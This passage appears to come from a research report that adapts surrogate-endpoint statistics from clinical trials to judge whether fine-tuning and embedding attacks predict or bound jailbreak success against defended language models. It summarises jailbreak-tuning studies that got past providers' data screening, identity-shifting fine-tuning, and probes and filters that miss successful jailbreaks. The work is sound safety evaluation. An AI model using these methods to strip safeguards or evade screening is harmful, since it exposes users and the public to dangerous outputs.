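The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). He proposed that a measurement is a surrogate if a test for *any* effect of the treatment on the measurement is also a valid test for any effect on the true endpoint. He considered also requiring information about the size of the effect, but thought a purely qualitative link would be much easier to apply.

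Let *Z* show whether the model has the defence (1) or not (0). For a given request, let *S* = 1 if the proxy attack succeeds and *T* = 1 if the target attack succeeds. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, wrote Prentice's main condition for yes-or-no outcomes as:

P(*T* = 1 | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* = 1 | *S*)

Prentice required that, once the evaluator knows whether the proxy attack worked on a request, learning whether the model had the defence gives no further information about whether the jailbreak works on it. Prentice also required the surrogate to be informative, meaning that the jailbreak's success rate differs between requests where the proxy works and requests where it fails.

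The guarantee follows from splitting the jailbreak's success rate by the proxy result:

P(*T* = 1 | *Z*) = P(*T* = 1 | *S* = 1, *Z*) P(*S* = 1 | *Z*) + P(*T* = 1 | *S* = 0, *Z*) P(*S* = 0 | *Z*)

Under Prentice's condition, *Z* drops out of the jailbreak probabilities on the right and remains only in the proxy's success and failure rates. If the defence leaves those rates unchanged, the jailbreak's success rate cannot change either. Subtracting the undefended version of the equation from the defended one gives a stronger result:

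change in jailbreak success = [P(*T* = 1 | *S* = 1) − P(*T* = 1 | *S* = 0)] × change in proxy success

Suppose a jailbreak works on 40% of the requests where fine-tuning succeeds and 10% of those where it fails. A defence that cuts fine-tuning success by 40 points then cuts jailbreak success by 0.3 × 40, or 12 points. If the term in square brackets is positive, the two rates move in the same direction and the paradox cannot occur.

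The 100 requests in the earlier example violate the condition. Before the defence, fine-tuning succeeds on 70 requests, and the jailbreak works on none of those. After the defence, fine-tuning succeeds on 30, and the jailbreak works on all of them.

The link between the two rates becomes less reliable when the surrogate has more than two values. In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) constructed data for 1,000 patients, half of them treated, with a three-valued surrogate. The data satisfy Prentice's condition, and the outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at the three levels. Treatment changes the share of patients at each level from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. These changes cancel out, so the outcome occurs in 56% of patients in both groups. Similarly, if a judge graded answers to the proxy attack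 as refusals, partial answers or full answers, a defence could shift many answers between grades without changing how often jailbreaks succeed.

Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how hard it is to choose a measurement that meets his condition. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but strict enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they had attended screening. These requirements conflict, and judging a proxy attack involves a similar conflict. If the judge counts any partial answer as a success, the successes will include both vague and detailed answers, and a defence may change the proportion of each. If the judge counts only complete answers, the failures will include nearly complete ones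 that a jailbreak might turn into full answers.

The condition also applies only to the treatments being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in trials of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in trials of drugs that lower cholesterol.

Data can refute the condition more easily than confirm it, because the evaluator would have to show that the defence has *no* remaining effect once the proxy result is known, and a small test may miss a real effect. Even a perfect statistical fit would leave the causal question open. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that Prentice's model ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and that adjusting for a surrogate in the analysis is not the same as controlling it in an experiment.

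Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his condition. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group had important improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but not the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. A more recent checklist for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

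### Freedman's proportion explained

Freedman and his co-authors wanted a measure of how nearly a surrogate meets Prentice's condition. They first estimated the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, τ, and then estimated it again after adjusting for the surrogate, τₐ. The *proportion explained* is:

PE = 1 − τₐ/τ

PE is 1 if the surrogate accounts for the whole effect, because none of it remains after the adjustment, and 0 if the adjustment leaves the effect unchanged.

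Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men with high cholesterol. Heart attacks or deaths from heart disease occurred in 6.9% of men on the drug and 8.8% of men on placebo. The drug's estimated effect, measured as a change in the logarithm of the odds, was −0.261 before adjusting for cholesterol and −0.131 afterwards. Cholesterol therefore seemed to explain half the benefit, but the 95% confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that the interval was too wide to be useful.

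The interval was so wide because PE divides by the drug's total effect, which was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated a trial's chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least half the effect. With an effect twice its standard error, and the two estimates of the effect as closely correlated as in the cholestyramine trial, the chance was 39%. At four times the standard error, it was 92%. Even at eight times, the chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three-quarters of the effect was only 73%.

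Evaluators can reach this precision more easily than most drug trials can, because running a few hundred more requests costs far less than recruiting as many patients. Suppose a defence cuts a held-out jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 40%, and the evaluator tests 200 requests on each version of the model. If the results are independent, the effect is about four times its standard error.

Better precision would not fix PE itself, because despite its name it is not a true proportion and can fall below 0 or above 1. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, lists estimates of 1.34 for a surrogate in ovarian cancer and −0.94 in one analysis of schizophrenia data. In the 100-request example, the defence raises jailbreak success by 30 points. Adjusting for the fine-tuning result in a simple linear regression increases the estimated effect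 to 50 points, so PE is 1 − 50/30, or about −67%. Freedman and colleagues would have stopped before this calculation, because their procedure first checks whether the relationship between surrogate and outcome differs between the treatment groups, and here it differs completely.

PE is also undefined when the treatment has no total effect on the outcome, as *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes for a modern version of the formula. This is awkward for an evaluator because the test should detect a defence that blocks the proxy but does nothing against jailbreaks.

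### Principal surrogacy

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin approached the problem by asking what would happen to the same patient under each treatment. For a proxy attack with yes-or-no results, their method sorts requests into four groups, or *principal strata*:

- The proxy succeeds with and without the defence.
- The proxy fails with and without the defence.
- The proxy succeeds only without the defence.
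- The proxy succeeds only with the defence.

The proxy is a *principal surrogate* if the defence has no average effect on jailbreak success within either of the groups where the proxy result stays the same. In the notation of potential outcomes, *S*(0) and *S*(1) are a request's proxy results without and with the defence, and *T*(0) and *T*(1) are its jailbreak results. The criterion is:

P(*T*(1) = 1 | *S*(0) = *S*(1) = *s*) = P(*T*(0) = 1 | *S*(0) = *S*(1) = *s*), for *s* = 0 and *s* = 1

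Frangakis and Rubin called this property *causal necessity*, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only where it affects the surrogate. They also required the surrogate to predict the outcome well in a future study that measures only the surrogate.

Doctors cannot sort patients this way, because they see each patient's result under only one treatment. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out that even infinitely many randomised trials would not show how a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome are related in individual patients. Evaluators can sort requests by testing both versions of the model on each one. They would need to repeat the attacks, though, because a model's answers vary between runs and some requests would otherwise switch groups by chance.

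If jailbreak success rises among requests whose proxy result stayed the same, the defence must have affected jailbreaks in a way the proxy doesn't measure. Principal surrogacy can detect this, but it places no restriction on requests whose proxy result changed. In the 100-request example, every fine-tuning result changed, so the two groups that the criterion applies to are empty. The proxy therefore satisfies causal necessity even though jailbreaks become more successful.

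Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, went further by measuring how well a treatment's effects on the surrogate predict its effects on the outcome. An evaluator could apply this by reporting the change in jailbreak success separately for all four groups. In the example, blocking fine-tuning on group A would show no benefit against the jailbreak, and every new success on group B would come with a new jailbreak.

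### Effects across many trials

The criteria so far can all draw on a single comparison, which makes it difficult to predict the next treatment's effect. Buyse and Molenberghs used the *relative effect*, the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the surrogate, to illustrate the problem. If one defence cuts proxy success by 40 points and jailbreak success by 20, the relative effect is 0.5, and an evaluator might expect a 10-point benefit from a defence that cuts proxy success by 20. Molenberghs describes this as fitting a straight line through the origin "based on one point", and any single defence would fit such a line perfectly.

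Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues therefore analysed many trials together. Their model for patient *j* in trial *i* is:

*Sᵢⱼ* = μ_S*ᵢ* + α*ᵢZᵢⱼ* + ε_S*ᵢⱼ*

*Tᵢⱼ* = μ_T*ᵢ* + β*ᵢZᵢⱼ* + ε_T*ᵢⱼ*

For proxy attacks, *i* is a defence compared with the same model undefended, and *j* is a request. The μ terms are the average results without the defence. α*ᵢ* is the defence's effect on the proxy, β*ᵢ* is its effect on the target attacks, and the ε terms are the differences between individual requests that remain. (For yes-or-no results, statisticians fit a version of the model with hidden continuous scores.)

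The model separates two kinds of association. *R²_indiv* is the squared correlation between ε_S and ε_T, so it measures how well the proxy predicts which requests a jailbreak will work on. *R²_trial* is the share of the variation in β*ᵢ* that α*ᵢ* and μ_S*ᵢ* predict, so it measures how well the proxy predicts which defences reduce jailbreaks, and it is the only one of the two that is relevant to choosing a defence.

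*R²_trial* and *R²_indiv* can differ considerably. In a trial of a treatment for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, researchers tested whether vision at six months could stand in for vision at one year. They treated each of 36 medical centres as a small trial. Molenberghs reports an *R²_trial* of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.86) and an *R²_indiv* of 0.48 (0.38 to 0.59). A schizophrenia analysis, using a closely related measure, gave 0.85 across trials but 0.39 for individual patients. Similarly, a proxy attack could be a poor predictor of which requests a jailbreak will unlock and still predict how much each defence will help.

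A high *R²_trial* supports predicting a new defence's effect on unseen jailbreaks from its effect on the proxy. The prediction has three sources of error. The evaluator measures the effect on the proxy imprecisely and estimates the line from a limited number of defences, and defences would scatter around the line even with perfect measurement. More requests reduce the first error and more defences reduce the second, but neither removes the third, which has variance (1 − *R²_trial*) × Var(β).

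### The surrogate threshold effect

In 2006, Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the *surrogate threshold effect*, which gives researchers a minimum result to aim for. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the true endpoint. For a proxy attack, it is the smallest reduction in proxy success for which the prediction interval for the change in jailbreak success is entirely below zero.

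Suppose defences' effects on jailbreak success have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each 10-point cut in proxy success predicts a 5-point cut in jailbreak success. If *R²_trial* is 0.9 and the evaluator has no measurement error, the standard deviation around the prediction is 15 × √0.1, or 4.7 points. A 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 times that, or 9.3 points, either side of the prediction. For the interval to exclude zero, the predicted cut in jailbreak success must be larger than 9.3 points, so the defence must cut proxy success by about 19 points.

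With an *R²_trial* of 0.5 and the same slope, the required cut rises to about 42 points. If the proxy worked on only 35% of requests before the defence, its success rate could not fall that far, and the evaluator would know before running the test that this proxy could not show a benefit.

These figures assume an unlimited collection of defences and unlimited requests. Molenberghs also defines versions of the threshold for a limited collection, and for a limited collection with a limited new trial. Those versions are the realistic ones for an evaluator, and their extra uncertainty generally raises the threshold.

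Some agencies instead set a minimum *R²*. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses fixed cut-offs, according to Weir and Taylor, who think the context should matter too. The threshold effect has the advantage of being in the same units as the proxy result, so a developer can tell directly whether a defence meets it.

Both measures apply only if the new defence could plausibly have belonged to the collection. A line fitted to twenty variants of refusal training may be a poor guide to unlearning, however high the *R²*, just as statins were a poor guide to torcetrapib.

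### Extra conditions that rule out the paradox

Evaluators may have too few defences to estimate *R²_trial* but still want to know that a better proxy result doesn't conceal more jailbreaks. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, describe a pair of conditions that Wu and colleagues had proposed in 2011. For a yes-or-no proxy attack, they are:

- On either the defended or the undefended model, jailbreaks succeed at least as often on requests where the proxy succeeds as on requests where it fails.
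- Among requests with the same proxy result, jailbreaks succeed no more often on the defended model than on the undefended one.

Suppose the first condition holds on the undefended model. We can split the defence's effect on the jailbreak rate into two steps. First, the proxy succeeds on fewer requests. This cannot raise the jailbreak rate, because jailbreaks work at least as well on requests where the proxy succeeds as on those where it fails. Then the jailbreak's success rate at each proxy result changes, and under the second condition it can fall but not rise. The jailbreak rate therefore cannot increase. If the first condition holds on the defended model, the same argument works with the steps in the opposite order.

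The 100-request example meets the first condition but violates the second. Where fine-tuning succeeds, jailbreak success rises from 0% on the undefended model to 100% on the defended one. An evaluator can check both conditions on held-out attacks but can only assume them for future attacks. The check adds little about the held-out attack itself, because the evaluator can directly measure whether its success rate rose. It is more useful as evidence of how attacks behave in general.

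Ma and colleagues offer a safeguard that concerns individuals instead of averages. If the surrogate is strong and has only two values, the share of patients whom the treatment harms is at most the share whose surrogate it worsens plus the share for whom a better surrogate is itself harmful. For attacks, this limits the share of requests that the defence can newly expose to the jailbreak. In the example, the defence newly exposes 30% of requests to fine-tuning, and removing the shared weakness never helps the jailbreak, so the limit is 30%. The jailbreak newly unlocks exactly that share.

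The same fall in the proxy's success rate can therefore support different conclusions. If fine-tuning stops working on 40 requests and starts working on no new ones, a strong surrogate rules out new jailbreaks, as long as removing the weakness never helps a jailbreak. If it stops working on 70 and starts working on 30 others, the rate falls by the same amount, but the evaluator has reason to worry about new jailbreaks. Evaluators should therefore report new successes separately from the overall rate.

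The guarantee depends heavily on the surrogate being strong. Ma and colleagues construct a case that satisfies Prentice's condition and in which the treatment never worsens the surrogate and a better surrogate never harms anyone. The treatment improves the outcome by 3 percentage points on average but still harms 23.5% of individuals. A defence could similarly reduce jailbreaks overall while making them easier for some requests, and an evaluator would want to know whether those include the most dangerous requests.

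### Matching the criteria to the claims

| Evidence | What it supports | Ranking claim | Predictive claim | Bounding claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across requests in one model | Which requests are vulnerable in that model | No | No | No |
| Prentice's condition | No effect on the proxy means no effect on jailbreaks | Defended against undefended model, if results are yes-or-no and the attacks tend to succeed together | Only if the jailbreak's success rates at each proxy result stay the same | No |
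| Proportion explained | How nearly one comparison meets Prentice's condition | Weak support | Weak support | No |
| Principal surrogacy | No average effect on jailbreaks where the proxy result stays the same | No | Only with estimates for requests whose proxy result changed | No |
| *R²_trial* | How closely effects on the proxy and on jailbreaks move together across defences | Yes, for similar defences, if the line slopes upwards and the gaps exceed the error | Yes, with the fitted line and its margin | No |
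| Surrogate threshold effect | Whether a cut in proxy success is large enough to predict fewer jailbreaks | Defended against undefended model | Predicts a benefit, but not its exact size | No |

Biostatisticians designed none of these criteria to test whether a surrogate bounds an outcome. They had little reason to, because most surrogates and outcomes have different units, and a blood pressure in millimetres of mercury can't be meaningfully compared with a rate of strokes. An evaluator can compare the success rates of two attacks directly, because both are percentages of the same requests.

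A strong trial-level association can exist without a bound. In scenario 1 at the start of this section, *R²* is 1 but jailbreaks beat the proxy by 20 points against every defence. A bound can also hold when the proxy ranks the defended and undefended models in the wrong order, as in the 100-request example. There, the proxy succeeds on 70% of requests before the defence and 30% after it, while the jailbreak succeeds on 0% and then 30%, so the proxy's rate is never below the jailbreak's. An evaluator who claimed only that the jailbreak would succeed on at most 30% of requests would have been correct.

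A trial-level prediction interval describes the range of results to expect from attacks like those in the collection. Its upper end can't substitute for a bound, because future attackers will look for whatever works better. To support a bounding claim, an evaluator has to compare the proxy with the strongest held-out attack on each defence, count the cases in which the proxy does worse, and have some reason to expect that future attacks will not be stronger still.

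## Reasons to expect one attack to predict or bound another

An evaluator can count how often a proxy attack has outdone known jailbreaks, but applying that count to jailbreaks nobody has written requires some reason to think the proxy is related to them. Attacks on a model's embeddings are logically related to jailbreaks because the model turns every prompt into a sequence of embeddings. An attacker who can set the embeddings directly can therefore do anything a person typing a prompt can do, and more. The argument for fine-tuning attacks is less simple. It depends on how far changes to the weights can imitate the effects of prompts, and on whether fine-tuning exploits the same weaknesses as jailbreaks.

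### The subset argument

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, discuss *soft prompts*, which are sequences of freely chosen embeddings. Every token prompt has a matching soft prompt, made of the embeddings the model would look up for those tokens, but many soft prompts match no text. Let *A*(*s*) be the share of harmful requests that the model answers when the attacker adds the embeddings *s*, and let *E*(*S*) be the embeddings of a token prompt *S*. Then:

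max *A*(*s*) over all embedding sequences of length *n* ≥ max *A*(*E*(*S*)) over all token prompts of length *n*

The inequality holds because every option on the right is also an option on the left. The extra options on the left also affect what models output. Petrov and his co-authors tried each of the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single embedding instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions, and their search was not exhaustive.

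To treat an embedding attack's success rate as a ceiling on jailbreaks, an evaluator needs four premises:

- The embedding attack controls every position in the input that the jailbreak controls.
- It can set those embeddings to any value.
- Its search finds the most successful sequence.
- Either both attacks use one sequence for all requests, or both can use a different one for each request.

Real attacks often violate these conditions. For example, the result of an attack on 20 embeddings doesn't logically imply anything about a jailbreak several pages long, or about a conversation in which the attacker adapts each message to the model's last reply.

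The search may also miss the best embedding attack. Suppose the best attack would succeed on 80% of requests, but the optimiser finds one that succeeds on only 35%. A jailbreak that succeeds on 50% would satisfy the inequality and still beat the attack the evaluator found. The optimiser's objective also usually differs slightly from the judge's score, because the optimiser makes a set of sample answers more probable, while the judge scores what the model actually writes. An evaluator can start the search from the embeddings of each known jailbreak and keep whichever sequence the judge scores highest. The attack will then do at least as well as those jailbreaks on the requests used in the search, but an unseen jailbreak could still beat it.

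The argument also fails if the size of the disturbance is limited, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Swapping one token for another moves the embedding by the distance between their embeddings, and if that distance is greater than ε, the attack cannot reproduce the swap. If ε is small enough, the attack cannot reproduce any prompt except the original.

Removing the limit fixes this, but it also allows many attacks that no prompt could match. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that optimised embeddings often stop working when each one is replaced by the nearest real token. A prompt further from the optimised embeddings might still work, but the result suggests that a model could look very vulnerable to embedding attacks yet be fairly resistant to anything a user can type.

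The last premise matters because real attackers can write a different prompt for each request, whereas Che and colleagues optimised each of their attacks to work on any request. Suppose one prompt works on half the requests and another works on the other half, but no single sequence of embeddings works on more than 60%. An attacker who picks the right prompt for each request will succeed every time, while the universal embedding attack will succeed on at most 60% of requests.

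Che and colleagues chose universal attacks so that a success would show what the model could do, rather than only that the attack had forced out a particular answer. For example, Petrov and colleagues designed a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that outputs any chosen sequence of tokens when given a single embedding that encodes it. Ordinary models do not work this way, but an embedding tailored to one request could still supply part of the answer. An evaluator therefore has to choose between a universal attack, which may be weaker than tailored jailbreaks, and a tailored attack, which may succeed even if the model has no dangerous knowledge.

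The layer an attack disturbs also matters. *Prefix-tuning* adds chosen activations at extra positions in every layer, and it can reproduce any soft prompt placed before the request by using the activations the model would have computed for that prompt. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this layer by layer, provided the request keeps the same positions and the prompt's activations don't depend on the request. The proof fails for models that read in both directions and have two or more layers, because the prompt's activations depend on the request from the second layer onwards.

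Chat models generally process text from left to right, so when a jailbreak puts its text after the request, as many do, the activations at those positions also depend on the request. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether prompts placed there are more powerful. An embedding attack avoids this dependence because it acts before the model has mixed information between positions. It is therefore easier to justify as a bound on typed jailbreaks than an attack on a later layer.

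### Can a change of weights do what a prompt does?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding a prompt can be equivalent to changing a model's weights. A typical layer begins with an *attention* step, which brings in information from other tokens. A small network then processes the result, starting by multiplying it by a weight matrix *W*. For a given token, let *a* be the output of the attention step without the prompt and *a_C* the output with it. The equivalent change of weights is:

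Δ*W* = *W*(*a_C* − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying the changed matrix by *a* gives *Wa* + *W*(*a_C* − *a*), which equals *Wa_C*. The rest of the network therefore receives exactly what it would have received with the prompt. (Layers that also carry their input forward unchanged need a further adjustment.)

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token and any layer. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extend it to complete models with modern designs in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025). They asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, changed the weights to compensate, and got almost the same probabilities for each next token.

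This comes close to showing that fine-tuning can do anything a jailbreak can, but the formula depends on *a* and *a_C*, which differ from token to token. Goldwaser and colleagues recalculated the weights for every token the model wrote, whereas a fine-tuning attack has to use one fixed set of weights for every token of every request. Dherin and colleagues also combined the separate changes into a fixed one, but only approximately. The result makes it plausible that a weight change could imitate a jailbreak, but it doesn't prove that one fixed change always can, or that a few steps of training would find it.

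Petrov and colleagues found much clearer evidence that weight changes can do things prompts cannot. Suppose an attacker adds one embedding before the request. If *A_ij* is the attention that token *i* gave to token *j* beforehand, the new attention in that layer is:

*A′_ij* = *A_ij*(1 − *A′_i0*)

Here *A′_i0* is the attention that token *i* gives to the added embedding. The attention to every token in the request shrinks by the same factor, so a token that received twice as much attention as another still does. Fine-tuning can change these proportions.

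In experiments on small transformers, one model could sort digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0%. Another model had learned four tasks but had no way to tell which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Prefix-tuning raised accuracy on each to at least 90%. In a larger model, prefix-tuning combined two known skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on a counting task that needed a new skill. In a four-layer model, LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%.

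Other theoretical work also finds limits to prompting. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a one-layer transformer cannot learn some datasets through soft prompts. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence from which the model infers its task, and conclude that overcoming some limits of prompting requires changing the weights.

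It is less clear how far the attention result explains the behaviour of large models. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix in one layer can alter the attention pattern in the next, and *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefix-tuning changes attention considerably in large language models. The latter paper suggests that prefix-tuning performs poorly for another reason.

The difference between learning a skill and eliciting it may not matter much for a model with refusal training, because the model still has the knowledge. Petrov and colleagues take the success of jailbreaks as a sign that safety training hides harmful skills without removing them.

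After successful unlearning, a short prompt may have no knowledge to elicit, while fine-tuning might teach the material again. The fine-tuning attack would then overestimate the risk from jailbreaks. It could still give an upper bound on that risk, but it might rank models incorrectly, because it could rate a model that has lost the knowledge as less safe than one that merely hides it well.

### Evidence that attacks exploit the same weaknesses

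If fine-tuning and jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, a defence that removes it should stop both. Che and colleagues looked for a shared weakness in their 65 models with unlearning by recording how much each of 11 attacks improved each model's score on questions about dangerous biology. They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying patterns that account for most of the differences in a table. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, which they took as a sign that the attacks work through related mechanisms.

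The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Sixty-four of the models were checkpoints from eight unlearning methods, each saved at eight points in training, so some of the shared variation may reflect how far the training had got. The strongest pattern also separated the two fine-tuning attacks that used biology papers from the other attacks, which counts against using those two to rank defences. In a separate test on nine models with refusal training or related changes, three patterns explained 96% of the variation, but nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways.

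*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found a more direct link. The researchers fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on harmful examples that each included a jailbreak, mixed with harmless examples to get past the companies' checks. They then asked for harmful help using the same jailbreak. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Jailbreaks that scored higher on the original models also tended to score higher after fine-tuning, even when the researchers excluded those that had scored zero before it.

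This correlation suggests that prompts and fine-tuning have something in common, but it runs across jailbreaks, not across defences. Both measurements also use the same jailbreak text, so they are not independent. Murphy and colleagues warn that they had few data points, and they cannot fully explain why adding a jailbreak makes fine-tuning so much more harmful.

Some of their other results suggest that a prompt's strength as a jailbreak is only part of the explanation. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples alone gave a score of about 0.35. Adding a harmless style instruction, such as a request to explain the answer as if to a five-year-old, raised the score to 0.7 or more, even though such instructions are not jailbreaks on their own. An evaluator who fine-tuned only on plain harmful examples would have measured at most half the harm that a similar attack could produce.

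Two fine-tuning attacks can also reach the same result in different ways. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked the chat model Llama 2 7B in two ways, each using ten training examples. One set of examples paired harmful requests with compliant answers. The other, an *identity-shifting* attack, trained the model to adopt a new identity and begin its answers by introducing itself. Each attack raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

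The researchers divided refusal into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal. To study recognition, they measured how clearly harmful and harmless requests differed in each layer's activations. In the original model, the difference was clear from about the 14th layer onwards. After training on explicit harmful examples, it faded sharply beyond the 19th layer. After the identity-shifting attack, it remained almost as clear as in the original model, but the model still complied.

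Both attacks also made the model less likely to start refusing, but through different components. To test the last stage, Leong and colleagues wrote the beginning of a refusal and let the model continue. Both attacked models struggled to finish it, and the identity-shifted model almost always went on to produce harmful content.

A defence that protects the recognition signal in the upper layers might stop the attack that uses explicit harmful examples but do nothing against the identity-shifting attack, which left that signal intact. An evaluator who ran only the explicit attack would then record a large improvement. Running several kinds of fine-tuning attack and taking the highest success rate is a safer basis for a bounding claim.

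Leong and colleagues studied one model and did not compare fine-tuning with jailbreaks. Still, if two fine-tuning attacks can differ this much, an evaluator should not infer from similar success rates that fine-tuning and jailbreaks share a mechanism. Che and colleagues cite the same findings when they warn that tampering attacks and input-space attacks may work differently.

### When a valid measure points the wrong way

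Instead of running an attack, an evaluator might look for signs of danger in the model's activations. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They added three learned embeddings near the start of the input, measured how much attention the final token gave them, and converted the result into a score between 0 and 1. They trained the score to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, which it did very well on new prompts from the same dataset.

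They then put 100 harmful and 100 benign requests to the model Llama 3.1 8B, each both plain and wrapped in a jailbreak. A separate model judged whether the answers were harmful. The researchers measured the score's accuracy by its *AUROC*. For jailbreak success, this is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means exactly backwards ranking.

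| Result | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests that got harmful output | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| AUROC for harmful against benign requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for successful against failed attacks | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the requests more than five times as successful and also made their scores indicate less harm. Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 succeeded, and these usually had lower scores than the ones that failed (AUROC 0.220, 95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343). The score also ranked plain requests backwards, so wrapping did not cause the reversal, although the plain-request result rests on only five successes.

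Luo and colleagues hypothesize that wrapping may weaken the features that mark a request as harmful and separately change the processes that determine whether the model complies. This fits the identity-shifting attack, in which the model complied although its activations still marked the request as harmful.

Four other internal signals showed the same reversal, with AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248 for success. The researchers also paired each of three models' scores with each model's answers. The confidence interval was entirely below chance in six of the nine pairings and entirely above it in none. They then tried seven stronger attacks on Llama, each with two judges. Of the 14 resulting intervals, six were below chance and none was above.

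However, these tests reused many of the same requests, and the researchers estimate that they amount to only about 2.5 independent tests. The judges also often disagreed. On the original wrapped requests, the second judge counted only 14 of the 27 successes, although the AUROC was still 0.220.

The activations did contain information about whether attacks would succeed. Luo and colleagues used the same activations to train a new score on whether attacks had worked, and its AUROC was 0.930. It fell to 0.875 on types of wrapping left out of training, and to 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks. The original score was good at the task it was trained for, but that task was different from predicting which attacks would succeed.

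Luo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity, which also apply to proxy attacks. Evidence for one kind does not establish the next. *Construct validity* means that the score ranks what its developers trained it to detect. *Outcome validity* means that it ranks actual success against a named model, according to a named judge. *Decision validity* means that a threshold still works as intended when conditions change.

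The audit shows why an evaluator needs to check a proxy against the success of held-out jailbreaks, even if the proxy is a good measure of something that sounds closely related. The audit did not test proxy attacks, so it is not evidence that a fine-tuning attack would rank defences in the wrong order.

### The model and the filters around it

Many developers add filters that check the user's input or the model's output. A proxy attack run on the model without those filters does not measure how well they work. A latent attack cannot test an input filter that reads text, because the attack changes the model's activations rather than the text.

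To predict how often jailbreaks will succeed against the complete system, an evaluator needs to know how many of the jailbreaks that succeed against the bare model are blocked by the filter. That share may be very different from the share of all jailbreaks it blocks. Luo and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a filter and set it to block about 5% of benign prompts. Of 100 attacks, 27 succeeded against the bare model. The filter blocked 35 of the 100, including 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. An evaluator who applied the overall blocking rate would expect the success rate to fall from 27% to about 18%, but it fell only to 23%.

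An upper bound on attack success against the bare model also holds for the complete system if the filters only block messages, because blocking cannot make a failed attack succeed. The ranking of models can change when filters are added, since a less robust model with a good filter may be safer than a more robust one without it.

Filters can also distort the proxy. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models often screen the training data, and Murphy and colleagues found that the largest share of harmful examples that consistently got past screening was about 2%. An outside evaluator who uses such a service might see the fine-tuning attack fail because of this screening, which doesn't apply to typed jailbreaks. The evaluator needs access without the screening to measure how vulnerable the model is, and has to send text jailbreaks through the complete system to measure how well the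 filters work.

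## Running the proxy attack so that its result can be trusted

A proxy attack can fail because the model resists it or because the evaluator ran it badly, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. In a fine-tuning attack, too low a learning rate barely changes the weights, while too high a rate can damage the model so much that its answers become useless. Either mistake can make a model look safe when a competent attacker would unlock it easily. An evaluator who then made a bounding claim would set the upper bound too low. A ranking could also be wrong if the settings suited one defence better than another.

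### How small changes overturned claims of durable safeguards

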